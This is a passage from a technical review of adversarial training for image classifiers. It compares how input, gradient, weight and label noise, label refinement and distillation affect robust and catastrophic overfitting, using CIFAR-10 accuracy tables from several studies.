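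With the layer, the lower of the two robust accuracies rose on all three datasets, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped by 11 points. The layer also adds noise at test time, which Schwinn and colleagues allowed for by averaging the attack over 100 noise draws. Even so, SPSA lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only one point, so the PGD figure of 57% is the better estimate of robustness. Schwinn and colleagues did not report results with the layer switched off, so the layer's effect on the trained weights can't be separated from the effect of noise during the attack. They also chose the checkpoint with the lowest adversarial validation loss, so the experiment gives no information about robust overfitting.

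### Does input noise reduce robust overfitting?

N-FGSM's good results come from short training runs. When de Jorge and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 with the long schedule of Rice and colleagues, it overfitted strongly, though it did not collapse.

| Method and checkpoint | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM, long schedule, best | 80.8% | 48.5% |
| N-FGSM, long schedule, last | 83.2% | 36.6% |
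| N-FGSM, short schedule, last | 80.6% | 48.1% |
| GradAlign, long schedule, best | 81.6% | 47.9% |
| GradAlign, long schedule, last | 84.1% | 36.2% |

N-FGSM lost 11.9 points of robust accuracy between its best and last checkpoints, and GradAlign lost 11.7. Wu, Xia and Wang measured a drop of 8.4 points for ten-step PGD training on the same type of network, though with a weaker test attack. Preventing catastrophic overfitting therefore did not reduce robust overfitting, with or without noise.

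Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Noise Augmentation Is All You Need For FGSM Fast Adversarial Training* that the two failures require different kinds of augmentation. Their one-step method, NoiseAug, is practically the same as N-FGSM. It uses a step of $1.25\epsilon$ and clips the attack around the noisy image, which cuts the step back to $\epsilon$. They also added the noise to ten-step PGD training, which makes their results more relevant to noise as a regulariser. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent after 30 epochs. The 8/255 one-step row uses Gaussian or uniform noise, and the 16/255 one-step row uses uniform noise.

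| Training | 8/255, clean | 8/255, robust | 16/255, clean | 16/255, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 0.0 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.3 | 46.9 | 58.5 | 26.9 |
| FGSM with noise | 80.2–81.0 | 48.3–48.4 | 62.5 | 28.2 |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.9 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 33.2 |
| Ten-step PGD with noise | 79.4 | 50.5 | 60.6 | 30.0 |

Noise kept one-step training from failing at both radii but didn't help PGD training much. With PGD at 8/255, it raised robust accuracy by 0.5 points, less than the standard deviation between runs, and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. At 16/255, it lowered robust accuracy by more than 3 points. These runs were too short to show much robust overfitting, so they don't rule out a benefit in longer training.

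Zhang and colleagues tested this in runs of 200 epochs. They compared noise with Cutout and mixup, which Rice and colleagues had also tried, and with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. All three reduced the late fall in robust accuracy, while noise brought little benefit. Their explanation is that changing an image's content produces more varied training examples than adding noise does. The evidence is a single plot without a table of values, and the paper doesn't give the noise level or the number of attack steps in training. But the result agrees with the long N-FGSM runs.

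The claim that changes to the content don't prevent catastrophic overfitting has weaker support. In that test, apparently at a radius of 16/255, one-step training with Cutout, mixup or CutMix ended with at most 0.1% robust accuracy, compared with 28.2% for noise. But clean accuracy was only 15% to 19% with those three methods and 15.5% without augmentation. Catastrophic overfitting normally leaves clean accuracy high, and plain FGSM had 73.8% clean accuracy at this radius in the main experiment. The networks trained without noise in this test had hardly learned to classify, so the comparison does not isolate catastrophic overfitting.

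Xing and colleagues counted random crops and flips as input noise and found that these greatly reduced the gap. Crops and flips also change an image's content, so this result is not evidence that random pixel noise reduces the gap.

### What input noise penalises

The expansion that turned weight noise into a penalty on curvature also works for inputs. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, used it to compare two kinds of noise in ordinary training, without adversarial examples. For Gaussian noise $\nu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$,

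$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(x+\nu) \approx \ell(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H_x),$$

where $H_x$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Gaussian noise therefore penalises curvature equally in all directions.

Impulse noise replaces a random share $m$ of the pixel values with black (0) or white (1). Its average isn't zero, because it pulls bright pixels down and dark pixels up, so a first-order term remains:

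$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\tilde x) \approx \ell(x) + m\,\big(\tfrac{1}{2}-x\big)^\top \nabla_x \ell(x) + \frac{m}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}\big(\tfrac{1}{2} - x_i + x_i^2\big).$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the noisy image and $H_{ii}$ are the diagonal entries of $H_x$. Wiemann and colleagues call the first-order term Jacobian regularisation, a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input. This penalty is strongest for black and white pixels and zero for mid-grey ones.

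However, that term can be negative, so it is not a true penalty on the size of the gradient. To first order, it equals the change in loss when every pixel moves a fraction $m$ of the way towards mid-grey. Minimising it mainly trains the network to handle lower contrast. The expansion assumes small changes, but the experiments replaced up to 65% of the pixel values.

Their training method switches the noise on for one epoch after every five clean ones. It also scales down the updates in noisy epochs. On CIFAR-100, a Wide ResNet had these error rates:

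| Ordinary training | Clean images | Corrupted images | Corrupted images, without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 25.7% | 52.6% | 47.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 24.9% | 47.5% | 43.2% |
| Impulse noise | 24.8% | 49.3% | 43.8% |

This test shows that input noise can help with corruptions it doesn't resemble, such as snow, and that it doesn't have to lower clean accuracy when most epochs use clean inputs. The gains don't measure robustness to attacks, because the corruptions are not chosen to fool the network.

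The curvature penalty is consistent with the effect of noise in one-step training. The input gradient changes by about $H_x\nu$ between an image and its noisy copy, so lower curvature keeps the two gradients more closely aligned. GradAlign enforces this alignment directly. Zhang and colleagues found that noise increased the similarity of the two gradients during FGSM training, while Cutout, mixup and CutMix did not.

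Random noise is also more likely to reach sharply curved directions in the input than in the weights. If no direction has negative curvature, a random shift in $d$ dimensions needs to be at most $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as a worst-case shift to have the same effect on the curvature term. This limit is about 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and about 3,300 for the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18.

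However, a network can still memorise the training images when the curvature around them is low. It can learn a smooth region with the right label around each image and still misclassify new ones. The noise also hardly changes how the network processes an image. At N-FGSM's default level for a radius of 8/255, the noise shifts the image along any fixed direction with a standard deviation of 0.036, about 2% of the length of an FGSM step.

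### One-step training in 2025 and 2026

N-FGSM's default settings do not always work. de Jorge and colleagues had to raise the noise to $3\epsilon$ for a PreAct ResNet-18 on SVHN at 12/255 and to $4\epsilon$ for a larger Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. The Wide ResNet then reached 25.0% robust accuracy, slightly below GradAlign's 26.3%. On SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255, the larger network needed a smaller attack step because increasing the noise worked less well. A single run takes little compute, but each new setting may require another search, which adds to the total.

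A newer paper, *SORA*, reports that N-FGSM failed at the usual radius of 8/255 on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, with 74.9% clean accuracy but only 1.9% under AutoAttack. The paper's own method reached 84.9% and 35.5%. The difference was smaller on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, where robust accuracy was 15.5% for N-FGSM and 18.6% for the paper's method. The comparison used a single published configuration for N-FGSM, which favours a method designed to work without tuning. But a separate search over the settings of earlier methods found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a significant loss on other datasets.

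The paper traces the collapse to perturbations of a fixed size. One collapsed network, trained at 8/255, had high accuracy against FGSM steps of 6/255 but much lower accuracy against steps of 2/255. The proposed remedy adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss:

$$\alpha^* = \min\!\Big(\alpha_{\max},\; \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Big), \qquad v \approx \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

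Here $g$ is the input gradient before the attack step, $g'$ is the gradient after it, and $v$ is a running average over batches. If the loss is linear, the gradients are equal, $v$ is 1 and the step takes its maximum size. A more curved loss gives a smaller $v$ and a shorter step. With the paper's settings, $\alpha_0 = 0.02$ and $\alpha_{\max} = 2\epsilon$, the step starts to shrink when $v$ falls below about 0.68. The attack and the weight update already compute both gradients, so the adjustment adds almost no computation.

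This method still uses noise, because it starts from a random point and draws each pixel's step uniformly between 0 and $\alpha^*$. On PathMNIST, removing the random step sizes lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the adaptive step lowered it to 17.2%. Adapting the attack to the curvature therefore mattered far more there than randomising its step size. The experiment kept the random start.

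Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, avoid noise altogether. They observed that one-step training collapses under the $\ell_\infty$ norm but not under the $\ell_2$ norm, and built a step that moves between the two:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g) \odot \left|\frac{g}{\|g\|_q}\right|^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1.$$

At $p=2$ each pixel moves in proportion to its gradient, and as $p$ grows the step approaches FGSM, which moves all pixels equally. A pixel whose gradient is a thousandth of the largest one moves a thousandth as far as the most sensitive pixel at $p=2$, a tenth as far at $p=4$ and 80% as far at $p=32$. In the CIFAR-10 runs, values of $p$ of 32 or more only delayed the collapse, while lower values prevented it but reduced robustness somewhat.

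Mehouachi and Jabari argue that the collapse occurs when a few pixels account for most of the gradient but the attack moves every pixel by the same amount. They measure this concentration with $(\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2)^2$, which ranges from 1, when a single pixel value accounts for the whole gradient, to $d$, when all contribute equally. Their method lowers $p$ as the gradient becomes more concentrated. They report robustness competitive with earlier one-step methods, so noise is not essential for preventing catastrophic overfitting.

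## Whether a narrower gap means a more robust model

Suppose that model A correctly classifies 85% of its training images and 45% of new images under attack, while model B manages 55% and 45%. The robust generalization gap is 40 points for A and 10 for B, yet an attack on new images succeeds equally often against both. The arithmetic is

$$\text{change in test accuracy} = \text{change in training accuracy} + \text{narrowing of the gap}.$$

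From A to B, the gap narrows by 30 points and training accuracy falls by 30, which leaves no gain on new images.

In the experiments with gradient and weight noise, part of the narrowing came from a worse fit to the training set, so the narrower gap only partly reflects a gain in robustness.

The gap can also be misleading when noise plays no part. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) studied a method in which a student network learns to reproduce the class probabilities given by a robust teacher network. Lee and Chung ran five versions of the method with each of two teachers. One teacher made confident predictions even on the hardest training images, and its students ended with an average gap of 53.2 points and an average accuracy of 40.7% under AutoAttack. The other teacher was much less certain about those images, and its students averaged 28.1 points and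 50.6%.

The teacher with the narrower gap was the more robust of the two, but this pattern did not hold among the five students of the uncertain teacher. The student with the narrowest gap, 22.3 points, had 49.6% robust accuracy, while the two with the widest gaps, 30.3 and 30.6 points, were the most robust at 52.7% and 52.1%.

### Slower fitting as a rival explanation

Noise may only slow the fitting of hard training images, so that a noisy run passes through the same stages as an ordinary one, but later. In the CIFAR-10 run by Wu, Xia and Wang, robust training accuracy was about 60% at the best checkpoint and 84% at the end, while robust test accuracy fell from about 53% to 43%. If noise slowed training enough for the run to end at the best checkpoint's accuracies, the final gap would shrink from 41 points to 7 and final robust test accuracy would rise by 10 points. The noise would look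 like a strong regulariser, but stopping the ordinary run early would have produced an equally good model in half the time.

To test whether noise does more than slow fitting, researchers would match each checkpoint from the noisy run to a noise-free checkpoint with the same robust training accuracy, then compare their robust test accuracy. The test accuracies should agree if noise only slows fitting, but can differ if it changes what the network learns. The matched checkpoints should also share a learning rate, because cutting the rate changes both training and test accuracy within a few epochs.

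A simpler test is to compare the best checkpoint of each run. Slower fitting delays the peak in robust test accuracy but does not raise it, so any gain from slower fitting alone should appear only at the last checkpoint.

Kulynych and colleagues, who studied gradient noise, and Xing and colleagues, who studied weight noise, didn't publish the figures needed for a comparison at equal training accuracy. Gradient noise roughly matched early stopping, which is the closest available result to a comparison of peaks and is what we would expect if the noise slowed fitting.

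### Memorising labels that no longer fit

Slower fitting would help only if fitting the hard images does harm. Adversarial training changes an image but keeps its label, and Dong, Liu and Shang (*Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, 2021) argue that this makes some labels wrong. For example, a photograph may clearly show a cat, while its attacked version has some features of a dog, so the right label would be 90% cat and 10% dog. Training still uses the label 100% cat. Over many such images, this is equivalent to mislabelling about 10% of them.

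They prove a lower bound on the share $p_e$ of wrong labels, which holds with probability $1-p$:

$$p_e \ge \frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{p}}.$$

Here $q$ is the average true probability of the assigned label on clean images, and $L$, $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ describe how steeply that probability changes and how much it curves around those images. The bound grows with the ambiguity of the data, $1-q$, and at first with the attack radius. At large radii the negative $\epsilon^2$ term dominates, so the bound does not imply that a stronger attack always makes the labels noisier.

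To test the idea without the rest of adversarial training, Dong, Liu and Shang made adversarial versions of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then ran ordinary training on these fixed images with the original labels. The network clearly overfitted on adversarial images at a radius of 16/255, but not on unaltered images or images with Gaussian noise at a radius of 80/255. Random input noise therefore does not cause this kind of overfitting, presumably because it doesn't push images towards another class.

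Networks have enough capacity to memorise wrong labels, even when trained on adversarial examples. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one. TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy, although plain PGD training failed to converge. The researchers attribute robust overfitting to networks memorising one-hot labels, which assign probability 1 to a single class, for images that don't warrant such certainty.

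The evidence is indirect. Robust overfitting did not occur at small attack radii, where the labels should still fit the perturbed images. The losses of two networks trained from different random seeds also had a rank correlation of 0.85, which means the same image was harder for both networks in about 92% of all pairs, so an image's difficulty is not specific to one training run.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training, and gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest. Robust test accuracy followed much the same course as with the original labels, but it declined steadily when the 5,000 easiest images were given random labels instead. The correct labels of the hardest images thus contributed almost nothing to robustness on new data.

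Removing the 10,000 hardest training images raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%. In a further test, networks reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images if they had trained on them and 0% if they had not. Lee and colleagues chose these images because networks get them wrong, which partly explains the 0%.

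Lee and Chung identified training images that 60 networks, covering six training methods and ten random seeds, all misclassified at their peak robust accuracy. They found 5,217 of these "unlearnable" images for a ResNet-18. When they replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a training set with unlearnable ones, robust overfitting grew with the share they replaced. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they varied the share of unlearnable images directly.

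The labels themselves are less clearly wrong. A person looking at an image altered by 8/255 would usually give it the original label. The number of unlearnable images also depends on the network, from 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 to 1,559 for a WideResNet-34-10. Lee and Chung conclude that these images depend on robust features that smaller networks cannot represent, so the network has to memorise incidental patterns instead. On this view, a network can fail to learn a label that is correct for the image.

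The number of unlearnable images does not predict how severely a network overfits. Wide ResNets have far fewer of them than a ResNet-18, but Rice and colleagues found that these networks still lose 7 to 8 points of robust accuracy. This may be because a large network has already memorised some hard images by the time its robust accuracy peaks, which would make them look learnable.

### What memorisation predicts for noise

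Gradient, weight and input noise all leave the labels alone. Cross-entropy with a one-hot label is lowest when the network gives that class probability 1, with or without noise on the gradient. Noise can therefore make a demanding label harder to fit, but it can't make the label more appropriate. The memorisation account leads to several predictions:

- Noise should lower robust training accuracy mostly on hard images, as long as it is weak enough to leave the easy ones alone.
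- The gain in robust test accuracy should be large at the last checkpoint and small at the best one, because most of the harmful memorisation comes after the peak.
- Longer training should bring the overfitting back, because the pull of an image's label builds up faster than random noise does.
- A method that corrects the labels should beat noise at the best checkpoint, because the labels are already too demanding before the peak.

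The account therefore agrees with the slower-fitting hypothesis on most points and explains why slower fitting would help. The gradient-noise results are consistent with the second prediction, but they lack clear figures for the best and last checkpoints. Testing the first prediction requires per-image accuracies, which are missing from the gradient-noise and weight-noise experiments.

Gaussian gradient noise with a fixed $\sigma$ is also likely to become smaller relative to the gradient just as robust overfitting begins, when it is most needed. Li, Yu and colleagues found in *Soften to Defend* that the length of the weight gradient stayed nearly constant until the first learning-rate cut and then grew, with fluctuations, to the end of training. In ordinary training on clean labels, the gradient instead shrinks as the network fits the data. They interpret the growth as a sign that the network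 is memorising noisy labels.

### NoiLIn: random labels as a regulariser

NoiLIn adds noise to the labels themselves. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NoiLIn*, deliberately give some training images wrong labels and draw a new selection every epoch:

1. Pick a share $\eta$ of the training images at random, starting at 5%, and change each label to another class.
2. Run one epoch of adversarial training with these labels, both in the attack and in the weight update.
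3. Measure robust accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images with correct labels.
4. If the sum of the latest eleven measurements is lower than the sum one epoch earlier, raise $\eta$ by a tenth of its value, up to a maximum of 60%.

The two sums share ten of their eleven terms, so the last step only checks whether robust accuracy is lower than it was eleven epochs earlier. Going from 5% to 60% takes 27 increases. The method therefore starts with little noise and adds more once robust overfitting appears, whereas Neelakantan and colleagues reduced gradient noise over the course of training.

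Using wrong labels only in the attack misdirects it, so the altered images resemble clean ones, which raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy. Using them only in the weight update reduces robust overfitting, and using the same wrong labels in both places works slightly better.

#### What the randomness adds

On average, NoiLIn is equivalent to label smoothing, which gives the correct class a probability of $1-\eta$ and divides $\eta$ among the other classes. Let $p$ be the network's predicted probabilities, $e_{\tilde y}$ the one-hot vector of the label in use and $\bar y$ the smoothed label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs is then

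$$p - e_{\tilde y} = (p - \bar y) + (\bar y - e_{\tilde y}).$$

The first bracket is the gradient under label smoothing. The second has mean zero, so it is a form of gradient noise. Unlike Gaussian noise, it acts only through the outputs for images in the batch, and it doesn't fade as the network fits them.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues isolated this second term by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with label smoothing that followed the same schedule as $\eta$. At the best checkpoint, NoiLIn and label smoothing both had an AutoAttack accuracy of 48.7%. At the last checkpoint, NoiLIn had 47.9% and label smoothing had 45.2%. Plain adversarial training had 48.1% at the best checkpoint and 43.3% at the last.

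The randomness added 2.7 points at the end of training and nothing measurable at the peak, as we would expect if the randomness slowed fitting. These figures appear to come from single runs, so a small gain at the peak could have gone unnoticed.

On Wide ResNets, NoiLIn raised the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training from 51.1% to 52.5% at the best checkpoint, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3 points, and from 45.3% to 50.6% at the last checkpoint. Slower fitting does not easily explain the gain at the best checkpoint, but the softer average label might, and there was no label-smoothing run on this network to test that. NoiLIn raised robust accuracy at the best checkpoint by 0.6 points with TRADES and by 0.2 points with TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation. The 0.2-point gain is too small to distinguish from chance, although clean accuracy at the same checkpoint rose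 from 84.5% to 86.7%.

#### The data-diversity explanation

Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute NoiLIn's success to data diversity. A network that sees an image with different labels in different epochs is in effect learning from a more varied dataset. To support this, they followed 30 training images over 120 epochs and found that each image's loss and gradient length varied more with NoiLIn than without it.

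Changing a label changes the loss almost by definition, so this measurement confirms that the labels varied but does little to explain why overfitting decreased. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can explain the benefit only intuitively. A simpler explanation is that a network can't memorise a label that keeps changing. Comparing training accuracy on hard and easy images could test this.

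### Noise against other remedies

Most alternatives to noise in the table below change the labels in a systematic way. Temporal ensembling, which Dong, Xu and colleagues added to adversarial training, keeps a running average $p_i$ of the network's predictions for each clean image:

$$p_i \leftarrow 0.9\,p_i + 0.1\,f_\theta(x_i).$$

A penalty pulls the prediction for the attacked image towards an average of predictions, so the network's confidence on hard images can stay low. Self-adaptive training similarly uses averaged predictions as labels.

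Li, Yu and colleagues use self-guided label refinement, which replaces the one-hot label with a mix of that label and a running average of the network's predictions on the clean and attacked images. Dong, Liu and Shang take the predictions from a teacher, a network of the same kind that has already been adversarially trained. They choose how much to soften these predictions and how much weight to give them in the mix by minimising the loss on attacked validation images.

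Weight averaging does almost the opposite of adding noise. It keeps a second copy of the network whose weights are averaged over many training steps, which largely cancels the random movements of single steps. Dong, Xu and colleagues tested it only together with two teachers, so their result does not isolate the effect of averaging.

The table covers CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 or PreAct ResNet-18 and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Accuracies are in per cent, and all robust accuracies are measured under AutoAttack. In the "plain" rows, the best checkpoint comes from early stopping. Training compute is estimated relative to ten-step adversarial training.

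| Study | Method | Clean, best | Clean, last | Robust, best | Robust, last | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Plain | 82.0 | 84.8 | 48.1 | 43.3 | None |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Label smoothing, NoiLIn schedule | 82.7 | 85.2 | 48.7 | 45.2 | About 2%, for validation |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | NoiLIn | 83.0 | 83.9 | 48.7 | 47.9 | About 2%, for validation |
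| Dong, Xu and colleagues | Plain | 83.8 | 84.8 | 47.7 | 41.8 | None |
| Dong, Xu and colleagues | Label smoothing | 82.7 | 85.2 | 49.0 | 44.4 | Almost none |
| Dong, Xu and colleagues | Self-adaptive training | 82.8 | 81.9 | 50.2 | 49.7 | Small |
| Dong, Xu and colleagues | Temporal ensembling | 82.4 | 82.8 | 50.6 | 49.6 | One forward pass per image |
| Dong, Xu and colleagues | Weight averaging with distillation | 84.8 | 85.3 | 50.4 | 49.8 | Two teachers |
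| Dong, Liu and Shang | Plain | 82.7 | 84.9 | 47.4 | 41.4 | None |
| Dong, Liu and Shang | Teacher labels, fixed settings | 82.9 | 85.5 | 48.8 | 46.3 | One teacher |
| Dong, Liu and Shang | Teacher labels, calibrated | 84.3 | 84.5 | 49.1 | 48.8 | One teacher |
| Li, Yu and colleagues | Plain | 80.7 | 82.4 | 47.7 | 40.2 | None |
| Li, Yu and colleagues | Self-guided label refinement | 82.9 | 83.0 | 51.2 | 50.2 | One forward pass per image |

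Methods can be ranked only against others in the same study, because training setups differ between studies. For example, NoiLIn used 120 epochs and temporal ensembling used 200. Dong, Xu and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint on the test set, which makes every method in their rows look slightly better. Gradient noise has no row because Kulynych and colleagues reported neither clean accuracy nor AutoAttack results.

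Li, Yu and colleagues also list several competing methods, but they probably copied some of the numbers from other papers. Their results for temporal ensembling under 20-step PGD match, after rounding, those of Dong, Xu and colleagues under 10-step PGD. Their row for teacher labels combines clean accuracies from the fixed version by Dong, Liu and Shang with AutoAttack accuracies from the calibrated version. The table in this report therefore includes only Li, Yu and colleagues' own method and its baseline.

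Within each study, the methods that refine labels with a network's own or a teacher's predictions raised the peak by 1.4 to 3.5 points. They therefore improve on early stopping, as the memorisation account predicts for methods that correct labels. Filtering out suspect images helped less. Dong, Xu and colleagues tried Co-teaching, in which two networks choose training images for each other. It ended at 48.5%, compared with 49.6% for temporal ensembling. They attribute the weaker result to the loss of training data.

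Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested both NoiLIn and temporal ensembling on a Wide ResNet. NoiLIn had robust accuracies of 52.5% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the last, against 52.2% and 50.3% for temporal ensembling. These differences are within the variation between runs, and clean accuracy was nearly equal. On this evidence, label noise can match one form of label refinement in a large network. It doesn't follow that Gaussian noise on the gradient, weights or inputs would do the same.

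#### Weight decay, augmentation and more data

Adaptive weight decay adjusts the $\ell_2$ penalty at every step so that the size of the penalty's gradient stays proportional to the size of the loss gradient. If the loss gradient grows after the first learning-rate cut, as Li, Yu and colleagues measured, the penalty grows with it, whereas Gaussian noise at a fixed $\sigma$ does not. No comparison in the table includes this method, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that NoiLIn made peak robust accuracy less sensitive to the choice of a fixed weight decay.

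In tests by Rice and colleagues, additional images combined with early stopping improved on early stopping alone, but cutout and mixup did not. More data eases the shortage of examples that encourages memorisation, and it can be combined with noise. NoiLIn with additional unlabelled images reached 59.9% under AutoAttack on a WideResNet-28-10, compared with 59.5% for an earlier method. Zhang, Xu and colleagues copied the earlier figure from a leaderboard, so the 0.4-point difference may come from other differences in training.

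Generated images can replace additional photographs, but a robust model trained on them isn't necessarily a good teacher. The overconfident teacher in Lee and Chung's comparison was a very large Wide ResNet whose name indicates that it was trained on 100 million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Its students lost an average of 7.2 points of robust accuracy between their peak and the end of training, while the uncertain teacher's students lost 0.5.

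The best student in that 2026 comparison learned from the uncertain teacher's probabilities and reached 52.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.3% clean accuracy. All five versions of distillation use such probabilities, not random noise, to regularise the student. The Moreau envelope method, which scored higher with a Wide ResNet and additional data, does not depend on added Gaussian noise either.
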